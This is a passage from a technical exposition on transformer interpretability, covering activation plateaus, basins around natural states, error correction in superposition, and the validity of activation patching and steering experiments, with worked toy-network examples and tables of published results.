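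Grouping states whose outputs are nearly equal gives well-defined classes when the outputs fall into separate clusters. The jumps make such clusters more plausible for some states, because most points on a path give an output close to that of one end. But most of these points are synthetic, and the outputs of other natural states may fill the gap between two outputs. Some pairs, such as "mist" and "dust", have no sharp break between them, so any dividing line would be partly arbitrary.

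### How layers sharpen the boundaries

In *Activation Plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced how the plateaus form in GPT-2 Large. They took pairs of prompts such as "The house was big" and "The house was in", moved gradually from one prompt's final-token state to the other's, and recorded the result at every later layer. The plateaus became flatter and the jump between them sharper with each layer. The sharpness depended mostly on the number of layers between the change and the measurement, although earlier layers had a somewhat stronger effect. This could explain why Janiak's curves were smoother when they started at layer 7, since fewer layers remained.

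Besides attention, each transformer layer has an MLP, a feedforward part that processes each position separately. The plateaus remained when Shinkle and Heimersheim fixed the attention outputs at their average along the path, but disappeared when they fixed the MLP outputs instead. A version of the model without layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors, gave almost the same curves as the original.

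They also measured the MLPs' Jacobians, the matrices that describe how strongly small changes in an MLP's input affect its output. The Jacobians were largest near the boundary between plateaus. These effects roughly multiply from layer to layer. For example, if ten layers each stretched the middle of a path 1.5 times as much as its ends, the middle would be stretched about 58 times as much overall. Most points on the path would then lie close to one end or the other, with a wide gap between the two groups.

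MLP units also changed sign more often per unit of distance near the boundary than elsewhere, which fits Black and colleagues' prediction that polytope boundaries are densest where meaning changes. So although a stable region contains many polytopes, their arrangement partly shows where the region's boundary is.

Training has a similar effect on classifiers. Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2026) study it in *How does training shape the Riemannian geometry of neural network representations?*, first released in 2023 as *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*. If J is the Jacobian of the map from the input to a hidden layer, the map magnifies a small volume of input space by

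√det(JᵀJ).

This applies when the hidden layer has at least as many dimensions as the input. Training increased the magnification near the boundaries between categories, both in small networks on two-dimensional tasks and in deeper image classifiers. In infinitely wide random networks, the magnification depends only on the input's distance from the origin, so it cannot follow the boundaries between categories.

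A correct classifier must separate the categories in its output, so some stretching of the output near the boundaries is nearly inevitable, as Zavatone-Veth and colleagues note about earlier work on outputs. Their own results are more informative because they concern hidden layers. However, they did not study language models, so the link to the boundaries in GPT-2 is an analogy, which Shinkle and Heimersheim also draw.

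*Metric Choice Determines Semantic Geometry in LLM Hidden States* found that distances between language model states generally grow with depth, mainly because the vectors become longer. Greater distance between states is therefore not enough to show that layers separate them. The curves that measure plateaus avoid this problem by comparing different parts of the same path.

### Plateaus that come from rounding

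Computer arithmetic produces a much smaller kind of plateau. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a small enough change to a vector can disappear in rounding and leave the output exactly the same. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) measured the largest such change in Llama-3.1-8B, using 32-bit numbers, and found that it averaged about 9 × 10⁻¹¹ across 4,096 directions.

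Activation plateaus are many orders of magnitude wider than rounding plateaus. In GPT-2 small, two natural states are typically about 50 units apart, and an activation plateau can extend over a substantial part of that distance. The output also changes slightly on an activation plateau, but not at all on a rounding plateau. Repeating an experiment at higher numerical precision can distinguish the two, because rounding plateaus shrink as precision increases.

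Rounding can also create false regions. Islam's group chose a point where the two most probable tokens were almost tied and recorded which token ranked first at each point of a grid 2 × 10⁻⁸ wide. In three such grids they found between 779 and 866 disconnected regions. Rounding errors produced most of these, so counting them would overstate how many separate parts a top-token class has.

### From a plateau to a whole class

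A plateau shows that the states around one natural state behave similarly, but not that all states with that behaviour form one region. None of these experiments was designed to test whether they do. Janiak and colleagues compared unrelated prompts, most of which probably led to different predictions. When the predictions differ, the output has to change somewhere along the path between the two states, so the comparison can only show how abruptly it changes. A test of whether equivalent states form one region would use two states that lead to the same token, such as the states after "very" and "rather" if both led to "quiet".

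Two states would belong to the same region if the prediction stayed the same all along the straight path between them. If the prediction changed and then changed back, they could still belong to the same region, because a curved path might connect them without changing the prediction.

For example, suppose the toy network that fires for exactly one bar also fires whenever a third unit, c, is above 1. Someone who looked only at the plane where c = 0 would still see the class as two separate half-planes. They are parts of one region, because a path can go from (1, 0, 0) up to (1, 0, 2), across to (0, 1, 2) and down to (0, 1, 0) without leaving the class.

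This connection may have no bearing on how the network works. If c never rises above 1 on real inputs, the path runs through states that the network never reaches. It would be more useful to ask whether a path exists that stays close to the states real inputs produce. Researchers would have to specify a distance, since the answer depends on what counts as close.

Slices can also make a plateau look wider than it is, because a slice shows only two of the 4,096 dimensions of OLMo-7B's states. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports that decision boundaries lie close to natural inputs within large subspaces, so a state that seems far from any boundary in one slice may be close to one in another direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that the most sensitive directions they tested changed the next-token distribution up to about 70 times as much as the least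 sensitive ones.

### What separate regions would mean

A class that consists of many regions at some layer is more open to the objection that it merely groups unlike causes. Each region might affect the output through different later components, in which case the regions would be better candidates for parts of the mechanism than the whole class.

But states in a single region can still produce the same behaviour by different routes. Suppose y fires when a > 0.5 or b > 0.5, and one intermediate unit checks a while another checks b. The states that make y fire form a single L-shaped region, because its two arms meet where a and b both exceed 0.5. Yet disabling the unit that checks a stops y from firing for (1, 0) but not for (0, 1). Two separate regions may also lead to the same components one layer later, so the membership test is needed to find out whether the routes differ, however many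 regions there are.

A single region cannot split in later layers, though separate regions can merge. At the last position of a fixed prompt, a layer of an ordinary transformer is a continuous function, so it maps a connected region to a connected set. Every state in that set leads to the same behaviour, so the set lies within one region of the class at the next layer. If the natural states in a class occupy ten regions at one layer, they occupy at most ten at the next.

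States that produce the same top token always form a single region by the end of the network. After the final normalisation, each logit is a linear function of the state, so the states for which "Rome" has the highest logit form one convex region. This is true even of an untrained model, so it is not evidence of a mechanism, but it would be informative if equivalent states came together much earlier.

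### Counting the regions

One could estimate the number of regions by fixing a prompt and changing only its last token. This gives one natural state per vocabulary item, all with the same downstream map. The experimenter would group the states by the top token they lead to, then link any two states in a group if the prediction stays the same along the whole straight path between them. If the prediction stays the same along the straight paths from h₁ to h₂ and from h₂ to h₃, but not along the one from h₁ to h₃, all three states still belong to one region, because a path from h₁ to h₃ can go through h₂.

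These states would occupy at most as many regions as there are linked sets, provided the steps along each path were small enough to catch any change in the prediction. The experimenter could lower this upper bound by finding curved paths between the sets, but a failed search would not prove that two sets are separate, since it might have missed a path. In a small ReLU network, researchers could get an exact count by finding the convex piece of the class in each polytope and checking which pieces touch, but a language model is far too large for this.

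The count would need controls. Paths should stay within a stated distance of natural states, and the experimenter should ignore changes in the prediction that disappear at higher numerical precision. Counting regions in an untrained model would give a baseline for how many arise without learning. Testing several prompts would show whether the result was specific to one context.

If almost every token had its own region just after the first layer, the class at that layer would be little more than a list of the inputs that lead to the same prediction. Repeating the count at later layers would show where the regions merge. If they merged well before the last layer, and earlier than in an untrained model, that would suggest the trained network brings equivalent states together as part of its computation. If they stayed apart until the last layer, the class would be a single region only there,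 where the linear form of the logits guarantees it.

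## Whether later layers keep states inside such regions

Behaviourally equivalent states may stay far apart until the last step. Alternatively, the layers in between may reduce differences within a region and increase those between regions. A late layer would then receive little information beyond which region the state came from, so its components could respond only to that. This would be evidence that the region has a role in the network's own processing.

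One can look for this by comparing distances before and after a block of layers. If G maps a state to its successor after the block, the stretch between two states is

‖G(h) − G(h′)‖ / ‖h − h′‖.

A region is a basin if the stretch is lower inside it than across its edge. The stretch inside a basin need not be below 1, because vectors in a transformer generally grow longer with depth. If the stretch is 1.2 inside the region and 12 across the edge, all distances grow, but distances within the region become ten times smaller relative to the gap between regions.

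Nikolaou's group proved that different prompts almost surely give different final vectors. Some trace of the original difference therefore survives even when layers shrink it, and a later layer could amplify that trace. So knowing which basin a state is in can make its other details only approximately irrelevant to what later layers compute.

### Why crowded representations need correction

In superposition, a network has more features than dimensions, so the features' directions in activation space cannot all be perpendicular. Reading one feature therefore picks up interference from other active features. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) put this interference at about √(k/d) for k active features with random directions in d dimensions. With 40 active features and 4,096 dimensions, that is about 0.1, on a scale where an absent feature reads as 0 and a present one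 as 1.

This noise does little harm if the network only stores the features, but computation can make it grow. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, showed how one layer can check whether both features in every pair are present, with far fewer neurons than there are pairs. Each neuron reads a small random set of features and fires if at least two of them are active. Averaging the outputs of the neurons that read both members of a pair gives a value near 1 if both are present and near 0 otherwise. The value is inexact because other active features sometimes make the same neurons fire. If the next layer computes with these values, it adds its own errors, and the total error may grow exponentially with depth.

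Their remedy is to alternate computing layers with error-correcting layers, which return the same features with much less interference. The correcting layer passes each neuron's summed input through a staircase function, one step of which is

r(x) = 3[ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3)].

This function is 0 up to x = 1/3, rises linearly to 1 at x = 2/3 and stays there. Inputs of 0.1 and 0.3 both become 0, while 0.4 and 0.6 become 0.2 and 0.8. So the layer removes small differences near 0 and 1, and triples differences between 1/3 and 2/3.

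Because the correction preserves features rather than outputs, a correcting layer keeps two combinations of features apart even if both lead to "Rome". They can merge only when a computing layer turns them into an answer. The theory therefore predicts regions that divide states more finely than behaviour does.

It is less clear whether real networks work this way. The construction assumes features that are either present or absent, with few present at once. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note that the result for deep networks rests on a proof sketch, and that proving suitable weights exist does not show that training finds them. They also describe a construction by Adler and Shavit whose layers can be stacked without accumulating error. Each layer recovers the features exactly before encoding them again, which removes the noise without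 separate correcting layers.

Li and colleagues show that a suitable non-linear code can support all the pairwise checks in a number of dimensions proportional to k, without giving each feature its own direction, so a small number of dimensions is not evidence for superposition either. Hänni and colleagues regarded the activation plateaus in GPT-2 as only weak evidence of an error-correcting mechanism.

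### The shape of a plateau's edge

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim predicted, more specifically, that a state should tolerate a larger push along a mixture of two feature directions than along either one alone. They reasoned that interference can point in almost any direction, so a network that corrects it should be less sensitive to generic directions than to feature directions.

They tested this by rotating a state a, without changing its length, towards a perpendicular unit vector u:

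a(α) = a cos α + ‖a‖ u sin α.

They rotated states at layer 2 and measured how far the state at the second-to-last layer moved, taking the median over 30 short texts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation angle α at which this movement exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the largest movement that the less effective direction could produce.

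Let α₁ and α₂ be the plateau-breaking angles for two perpendicular directions, and let φ set the mixture, so that 0° is the first direction alone and 90° is the second. They fitted the angles for all mixtures to a superellipse:

(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1.

The exponent p describes the shape of the plateau's edge. At p = 2 the edge is a circle in these rescaled coordinates, and a mixture breaks the plateau as easily as a pure direction. As p grows, the edge approaches a square, where each direction has its own threshold. If the two directions are equally sensitive, breaking the plateau takes a push 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large along an even mixture as along a pure direction. This factor is about 1.05 at p = 2.3 and 1.12 at p = 3, and it approaches about 1.41 as p goes to infinity.

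An exponent of 2 would not be enough for the correction that the theory requires. The response would be a quadratic function of the push, which has at most as many independent sensitive directions as the space has dimensions, so it could not favour more features than dimensions over all their mixtures.

In Gemma-2-9B, the median exponents were as follows.

| Type of direction | How they obtained it | Median p |
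|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | difference between average states for prompts that differ in one concept | 2.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder | learned by a network that rebuilds states from a few directions | 2.19 |
| MELBO | optimised to change later layers as much as possible | 2.16 |
| Random difference | difference between average states for unrelated texts | 2.02 |
| Random | drawn uniformly from all directions | 2.02 |
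| Principal component | directions along which natural states vary most | 1.97 |

The contrastive directions covered 33 concepts and languages, including gender, wealth, French and Python. The result held in five other models, and the mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across all models and changes to the method. The random differences are the most useful control because they are constructed in the same way as the contrastive directions, except that the paired texts share no concept. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually rotated the contrastive directions towards random ones, the exponent fell from about 2.4 to 2.

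The effect is small, since an exponent of 2.3 means an even mixture needs a push only about 5 per cent larger. The true effect may be stronger if the contrastive directions match the model's features imperfectly. In a toy network that removes noise from its input, where the features are known, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions, but between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. The toy network has only two layers, an unusual activation function and mostly random weights, so its numbers are a poor guide to language models.

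An exponent above 2 is not enough to identify a feature. In preliminary searches for directions with the highest exponents, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found some that did not otherwise behave like features. Such an exponent can also occur without superposition. For example, a network with two dimensions and two threshold units, each reading one dimension, has a square plateau but no more features than dimensions. The results are therefore better evidence of separate thresholds for certain directions than of computation in superposition.

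### Basins around natural states

Finlayson and colleagues looked for basins in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models. Besides the circles through two natural states, they followed circles through a single natural state in random directions. All points on such a circle have the same length, so any difference in length after a layer comes from that layer. Layers lengthened points near the natural state moderately and points further round the circle much more. Within this zone of low growth, there was often a small peak at the natural state.

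Synthetic states with the same mean and covariance as the real ones also fell within the low-growth zone, but not on the peak, and in many layers they shrank. A simple cut-off on growth separated real and synthetic states well. The score is the probability that a random state from one group ranks above a random state from the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best layers scored 0.965 for Qwen, 0.983 for Llama and 0.997 for OLMo, but layers near the end of the Llama and Qwen models scored close to 0.5.

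As the synthetic states passed through more layers, their growth became more like that of natural states. Finlayson's group interpret this as the states moving into natural regions. But two states can grow at the same rate without being near each other. Measuring the distance from the synthetic states to natural ones would test this more directly.

The barriers between natural states are better evidence of basins. A barrier is a peak in how fast the output changes on the way from one state to the other. On 128 new pairs of natural states, barrier height distinguished natural from synthetic pairs with scores between 0.938 and 0.996. Speed profiles for a single layer did not differ significantly between natural and synthetic pairs, so the barriers must build up over several layers. This fits Shinkle and Heimersheim's finding that each layer of GPT-2 Large sharpens the boundaries a little more.

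In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) similarly found that another kind of synthetic state, assembled from the directions of a sparse autoencoder, lacked the plateaus that natural states have. If later layers compress differences mainly around natural states, only part of a behavioural equivalence class can work as a basin, because the class also includes vectors that the network never produces.

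Finlayson's group ran some of their experiments with the preceding text removed, leaving only the marker that starts a sequence. This isolates the MLPs, which Shinkle and Heimersheim had linked to plateaus, because attention has almost no other tokens to read from. But removing the text also changes the downstream map, so the results may not hold when that text is present. The growth profiles did look similar when the group restored the text.

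### Steering a state into a basin

Steering means adding a vector to an internal state to change a model's behaviour. If basins affect behaviour, steering should work best when it moves a state into the right basin without overshooting it.

Finlayson's group first tried this with refusals. They defined the refusal direction as the difference between a chat model's average states for harmful and harmless requests. Many states had two basins along this direction. States from the answer to "Why is the sky blue?" lay in one, and states from the refusal to answer "How do I poison someone?" lay in the other. Moving only the first state of the sky answer into the refusal basin made the model refuse, and the states at later positions then also fell in that basin. The group demonstrated this on a few prompts and did not measure a success rate.

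They then tested steering from English to Chinese on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and 10,000 of other web text. The basin method adjusted the steering strength for each state so that the state landed at the lowest point of the neighbouring basin, where the block's output changes most slowly. They compared this with a single strength tuned on 1,000 examples. The table gives the results on the other web text, where the gain was larger. Some tokens, such as punctuation, belong to neither language.

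| How they chose the strength | Chinese next token | Non-Chinese next token |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, not tuned | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| Fixed, tuned | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Lowest point of the basin | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best strength for each state, found by trying them | 82.4% | 3.9% |

Moving from the tuned strength to the basin method reduced the share of non-Chinese tokens by 19 per cent, which is only 1.6 percentage points. On Wikipedia, the share of Chinese tokens rose from 68.1 to 69.1 per cent, still ten points below the share at the best possible strength.

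The experiment is still an informative move test, because the researchers chose each target by how the layers stretch activation space, not by the output it produced. However, small errors in the state matter least at the lowest point of a basin, so the method might work only because it avoids unstable points. The result also depends on one steering vector, although other vectors might have the same effect.

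### Basins and attractors

Finlayson's group call these regions "attracting basins", a term from the study of recurrent systems. In a Hopfield network, each stored pattern x* is an attractor, which means that the network's update f leaves it unchanged:

f(x*) = x*.

A fixed point's basin of attraction contains every starting state that ends at that point. Two states in the same basin become identical, so once the network has settled, its state carries no information about where in the basin it began.

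Each layer of a transformer applies a different update once, so the network has no state to settle into. Differences within a basin shrink only by a finite factor. If each of ten layers shrank a difference by 20 per cent relative to the surroundings, about 11 per cent of it would remain.

The basins of a transformer also depend on the layers at which the experimenter starts and stops measuring. Two states might have no barrier between them when measured over one layer but a high barrier over four. In a Hopfield network, by contrast, the attractor that a state eventually reaches determines its basin, however long the network takes to get there. A claim that a transformer has a basin is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the block of layers and the surrounding text.

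A language model generates text in repeated steps, running once for each new token and adding it to the text. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) treats one such step as the update and proposes two basins, one for correct answers and one for hallucinated ones. Intervening in layer 20 at a single step turned correct answers into wrong ones in 58 to 67 per cent of cases, but wrong answers into correct ones in at most 29 per cent. The paper infers that the hallucination basin is harder to leave.

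This is closer to a recurrent system, but the state at one layer does not by itself determine the next state, which also depends on all the text so far. The same feedback could explain why later states stayed in the refusal basin after a single intervention. Once the model has written the start of a refusal, that text makes further refusal more likely, even if no layer returns the states to the basin.

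### Explanations for the compression

Error correction is one of three explanations for why small changes to natural states have little effect. The second is learned robustness. A model that predicts text well has to respond similarly to inputs that differ in unimportant ways. Such inputs probably produce internal states that are close together, so training would favour plateaus even in a network without superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim accept that robustness could explain the plateaus alone, but point out that the difference between feature directions and random ones would still need explaining. Robustness could explain that difference too, if the model has learned to ignore small changes in each property that it reads separately.

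The third explanation is that natural states lie on or near a lower-dimensional surface, the data manifold, and that later layers move states that have left this surface back towards it. This would explain why synthetic states come to behave more like natural ones as they pass through the network. It could also explain the barriers without assuming separate basins, because a circular path between two natural states may leave the surface in the middle. Shinkle and Heimersheim raise a similar possibility for the boundaries between plateaus.

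In the manifold account, natural states form one continuous surface, so a path along it should meet no barrier. In the basin account, they form separate basins, so a path from one basin to another should meet a barrier. Both accounts could be partly right. Finlayson's group expect states for the same token in slightly different contexts to lie on a continuous surface, even though unrelated states have barriers between them.

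There is also direct evidence that layers correct one another in a different sense. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to partly cancel what the previous one had added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The pattern was absent in untrained models and emerged during training. Changing the strength of one layer's contribution also changed the next layer's correction.

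This correction could help compress differences by removing what one layer has added before other layers use it. But plateaus can occur without it, because GPT-2 has plateaus and Patrawala and colleagues found no such correction in it. The correction also cancels only some directions and reinforces others. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that layers add candidate features and later layers remove the inappropriate ones, which differs from drawing a state towards the centre of a region.

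All three explanations allow later layers to respond to a region as a unit, but they differ on which states share a region. If later layers correct features, states share a region when they have the same active features. If the cause is robustness, states share a region when their differences don't matter for prediction. If later layers return states to the data manifold, states share a region when they end up in the same part of the manifold. Only robustness ties the regions directly to behaviour, and even then two distant groups of states could produce the same behaviour but remain in separate regions.

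### Basins and behaviours

The measured basins do not match behaviours one to one. The English basin holds states from many texts with different next words, so it is much coarser than a class defined by the top token and fits better with a behaviour such as "continues in English". Likewise, the refusal basin holds states from different positions in a refusal, which lead to different next words but belong to the same kind of answer.

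Other basins are much narrower. Most pairs of randomly chosen natural states had barriers between them, including pairs that presumably both came from English text. The two results are compatible because the experiments tested different paths. A move from English towards Chinese can cross one large barrier, while a move between two English states crosses a smaller one. Large basins may therefore contain smaller ones.

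It is harder to tell whether several basins share one behaviour. Under the theory of error correction they should, since different features can lead to the same word. But Finlayson's group chose their pairs at random and did not sort them by the resulting prediction. A direct test would compare barriers between states that have the same top token with barriers between states that have different top tokens, keeping the surrounding text and the initial distance between states the same.

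If barriers were much lower between states with the same top token than between states with different top tokens, the layers would be grouping states by behaviour. If the barriers were just as high, the states sharing a top token would be split among many basins at that depth, although those basins could still merge in later layers.

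## What interventions on a class can and cannot establish

Most interventions, such as rotating a state, adding a steering vector or replacing part of a state, create internal states that the network never reaches by itself. The later layers produce an output for any possible vector, so a behavioural equivalence class has natural members, which real inputs produce, and created members, which only an experimenter produces. Testing a created member shows what the later layers can do with a vector, but they may handle the natural members of the same class differently.

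### The behavioural null space

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, ask when it matters that a patched state differs from all natural ones. They consider the difference harmless for many purposes if it lies in the behavioural null space. For a function ψ, such as the downstream map, and a set X of states, this is

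N(ψ, X) = {v : ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X}.

Adding such a v moves each state in X to another member of its own class. If ψ is linear, so that ψ(x) = Wx, the condition reduces to Wv = 0. This does not mention x, so the same changes are null for every state. For other functions the answer depends on X, and the null space can only shrink or stay the same as X grows, because each new state adds a condition:

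if X ⊆ X′, then N(ψ, X′) ⊆ N(ψ, X).

In the two-detector network with y as its only output, raising a by 1 leaves y on for all three pictures that contain a bar, so the change (1, 0) is in the null space for those three states. If X also includes the blank picture, the change is no longer in the null space, because raising a by 1 turns y on for that picture. The null space also need not be a flat subspace. Lowering a by 0.4 leaves y unchanged for all four pictures, but lowering it by twice as much turns y off for the vertical bar.

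In a transformer, ψ also depends on the surrounding prompt c, so the full condition is ψ(x + v, c) = ψ(x, c) for every state x in X and every context c in a set C. As with the states for France and Germany, a change can be null in one prompt but not in another. An experiment that finds no effect therefore shows only that the change is null for the states and contexts tested.

Whether it is harmless to put a network in an unnatural state also depends on the claim being tested. If later layers respond only to the sign of some coordinate, replacing a value of 3 with 0.2 may create a combination of values that never occurs naturally, but the result still supports the claim that only the sign matters. However, a change that leaves a weight matrix's output the same still alters the individual products summed to produce that output, so it could mislead someone studying single connections.

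It is hard to intervene on a network without producing unnatural states. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin, and an experimenter combines the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r). The result, (r, r), lies about 1.41r from the centre, outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that the only convex shapes that always contain such combinations are boxes aligned with the axes. They also tested three methods on Llama-based models: adding the difference between two average states, rebuilding states with a sparse autoencoder, and distributed alignment search. All three produced states further from the natural distribution than a comparison sample of natural states was. They caution that this alone does not invalidate the methods.

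### A route that no natural state uses

Grant and colleagues built a small network in which such a departure does matter. It has a four-number state h, three ReLU units and a score s:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

s = u₁ + u₂ + u₃.

The network assigns a state to class A if s is above zero. Each class has two natural states, A1 and A2 for class A and B1 and B2 for class B. The average of the A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and the average of the B states is (0, 0, 1, 0.5). To turn a B state into an A state, the experimenter adds the difference, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

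| State | h | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B2 patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches succeed, in that both scores rise above zero. But patched B1's score comes entirely from u₃, which is inactive in all four natural states. Grant and colleagues call such a route a hidden pathway. Patched B2's score comes from u₁, as A1's does. Patched B2 was not a natural state when the experimenter inserted it, but after one layer its three unit values are exactly those of the natural state A1.

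The same vector therefore moved two states into class A, one by a route the network normally uses and the other by a route it never uses. The output alone does not show which state took which route, but disabling u₃ does, because the score of patched B1 then drops to zero while patched B2 and the natural states keep their scores.

Grant and colleagues propose another check, which moves each patched state to the nearest weighted average of natural A states. They report that the decision then no longer flips, and conclude that the departure from natural states caused the flip. However, this check undoes both flips, including the one that used a normal route. It moves both patched states to the average of A1 and A2, the two natural members of class A. All three units are exactly zero at that average, so it is not itself a member of the class.

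This happens because the class is not convex. A1 and A2 lie in one region, since a path through (1, 1, 1, 0) joins them without leaving the class, but the midpoint of the straight line between them falls outside the class. If a patch fails after this correction, it could therefore be because the patch relied on a hidden pathway or because the class is not convex.

### A difference that appears only in other contexts

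Patched B1 can also behave differently from a natural A state later on. In an extended version of the network, a context supplies a number v₄, and a final layer computes a score for each of three classes:

y_A = u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃

y_B = 0.25

y_C = u₃ + v₄ − 1.

The network gives the answer with the highest score, choosing A in a tie. For patched B1, y_A is 0.25 and y_C is v₄ − 0.5, so the network answers A up to v₄ = 0.75 and C above that.

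| State | Answer at low v₄ | Answer becomes C when v₄ exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | A | 1.25 |
| A2 | A | 1.5 |
| B1 and B2 | B | 1.25 |
| B1 patched | A | 0.75 |
| B2 patched | A | 1.25 |

Grant and colleagues give v₄ = 1 as the threshold above which natural states could yield C. The threshold calculated from their own matrices is higher, because at v₄ = 1 class C scores 0 for every natural state, while class B always scores 0.25. Natural states can yield C only when v₄ exceeds 1.25, and A2 only when it exceeds 1.5. Only the patched state therefore gives C when v₄ is between 0.75 and 1.25, a range twice as wide as they state.

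They call this a dormant behavioural change: a change that is in the null space for one set of contexts, C₁, but not for the full set, C:

N(ψ, X, C₁) \ N(ψ, X, C).

Here the change is the difference between A1 and patched B1. An experimenter who tried only values of v₄ up to 0.75 would find the two states interchangeable. If the behaviour were instead defined as the answer in every context, A1 and patched B1 would belong to different classes. Patched B2 matches A1 in every context because the two are identical after the first layer.

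The network is hand-built, so it shows that a patched state can produce the behaviour of a class through a pathway the network does not normally use, but not how often this happens. Because nobody can test a language model in every context, Grant and colleagues recommend that experimenters report how far their patched states differ from natural ones outside the null space, and test whether the effects change with context.

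### The dispute over subspace patching

An earlier dispute concerned the same possibility in trained language models. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied patches that change a state along a single direction. If v is a vector of length 1, patching from state a into state b gives

b′ = b + (v·a − v·b)v.

Such a patch can work even if the network does not normally use the direction v. This can happen when v combines a disconnected direction, which varies between inputs but does not affect the output, with a dormant one, which affects the output but does not vary between inputs. For example, suppose a network turns an input x into the state (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Patching from the input 5 into the input 1 along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 5, as intended,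 but only because the patch changed h₂, which is zero on every real input.

Makelov and colleagues looked for this in GPT-2 small, using the task in which a model completes a sentence about two people with the recipient's name. Earlier work had traced the ability to attention heads and found no significant role for the MLP in layer 8. Makelov and colleagues searched that MLP, and the residual stream after the same layer, for a direction that encodes which name came first. They then removed the part of each direction that the relevant later weights map to zero. Those weights are the MLP's output weights and, for the residual stream, the query weights of the heads that copy a name to the output, which help determine where those heads attend.

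| What they patched | Fall in the model's preference for the right name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP state | −8% | 0.0% |
| Best direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Best direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of 100 per cent means that the model no longer prefers either name on average. Patching the whole MLP state slightly helped the model give the right name, but patching one direction inside it removed almost half of the preference. Removing the ignored part of that direction eliminated most of the effect, as expected if the patch had opened a dormant route. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect after the same removal.

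In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion", arguing that natural states usually vary in directions that later weights ignore, so a genuine representation may contain an ignored part. They also read the 4.2 per cent as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components share this task, so a single component that shifts half the preference matters even if it rarely flips the answer. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues learned and tested a direction on the same pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction would probably not generalise.

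Wu and colleagues also apply the removal test to the small network. The direction h₃ carries the signal there, but patching along it with its ignored part removed gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test seems to reject a genuine direction. However, this calculation does not rescale the remaining part to length 1, as the patching formula requires. Rescaling restores the output to 5, whereas Wu and colleagues expect it to move the output further from 5. The misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes the rescaled test, because the network has only one output number and the remaining part of both directions points along (0, 2, 1). The test is uninformative in the small network, but it can still distinguish between directions in GPT-2, where the MLP has 768 outputs.

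The two sides later came closer to agreement. The final version of Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) lists Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, as a co-author, and its abstract attributes the problem to "naïve approaches" to subspace interventions.

Both sides accept that the patched states belong to the class. In the small network, the natural state (5, 0, 5), the state (1, 0, 5) made by patching h₃, and the state (3, 2, 1) all give 5. The two sides disagree about whether it matters that (3, 2, 1) does so through h₂. It matters for a claim about how the network carries its input, but not for a claim about the output map.

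### Steering vectors with the same measured effect

The null space also bears on steering. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour cannot single out one vector as the representation of a trait such as politeness. Let J be the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the internal state. If Jv₀ = 0, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv,

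so v and v + v₀ have the same effect, as long as the effect is close to linear. The algebra is correct, but it assumes that a suitable v₀ exists. J depends on the state and the prompt, so for two vectors to be equivalent in general, v₀ has to be null in all of them. Venkatesh and Kurapath also note that transforming the activations and the weights together changes the vector without changing the behaviour. That is an equivalence between networks, not between two vectors in one network.

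The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B and tested three traits: formality, politeness and humour. For each trait, the vector v was the average difference between the model's states for 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. The experiments compared the texts that the model wrote with v and with v + v⊥, where v⊥ was a random vector perpendicular to v. A formula based mainly on word lists scored each text for the trait from 0 to 1.

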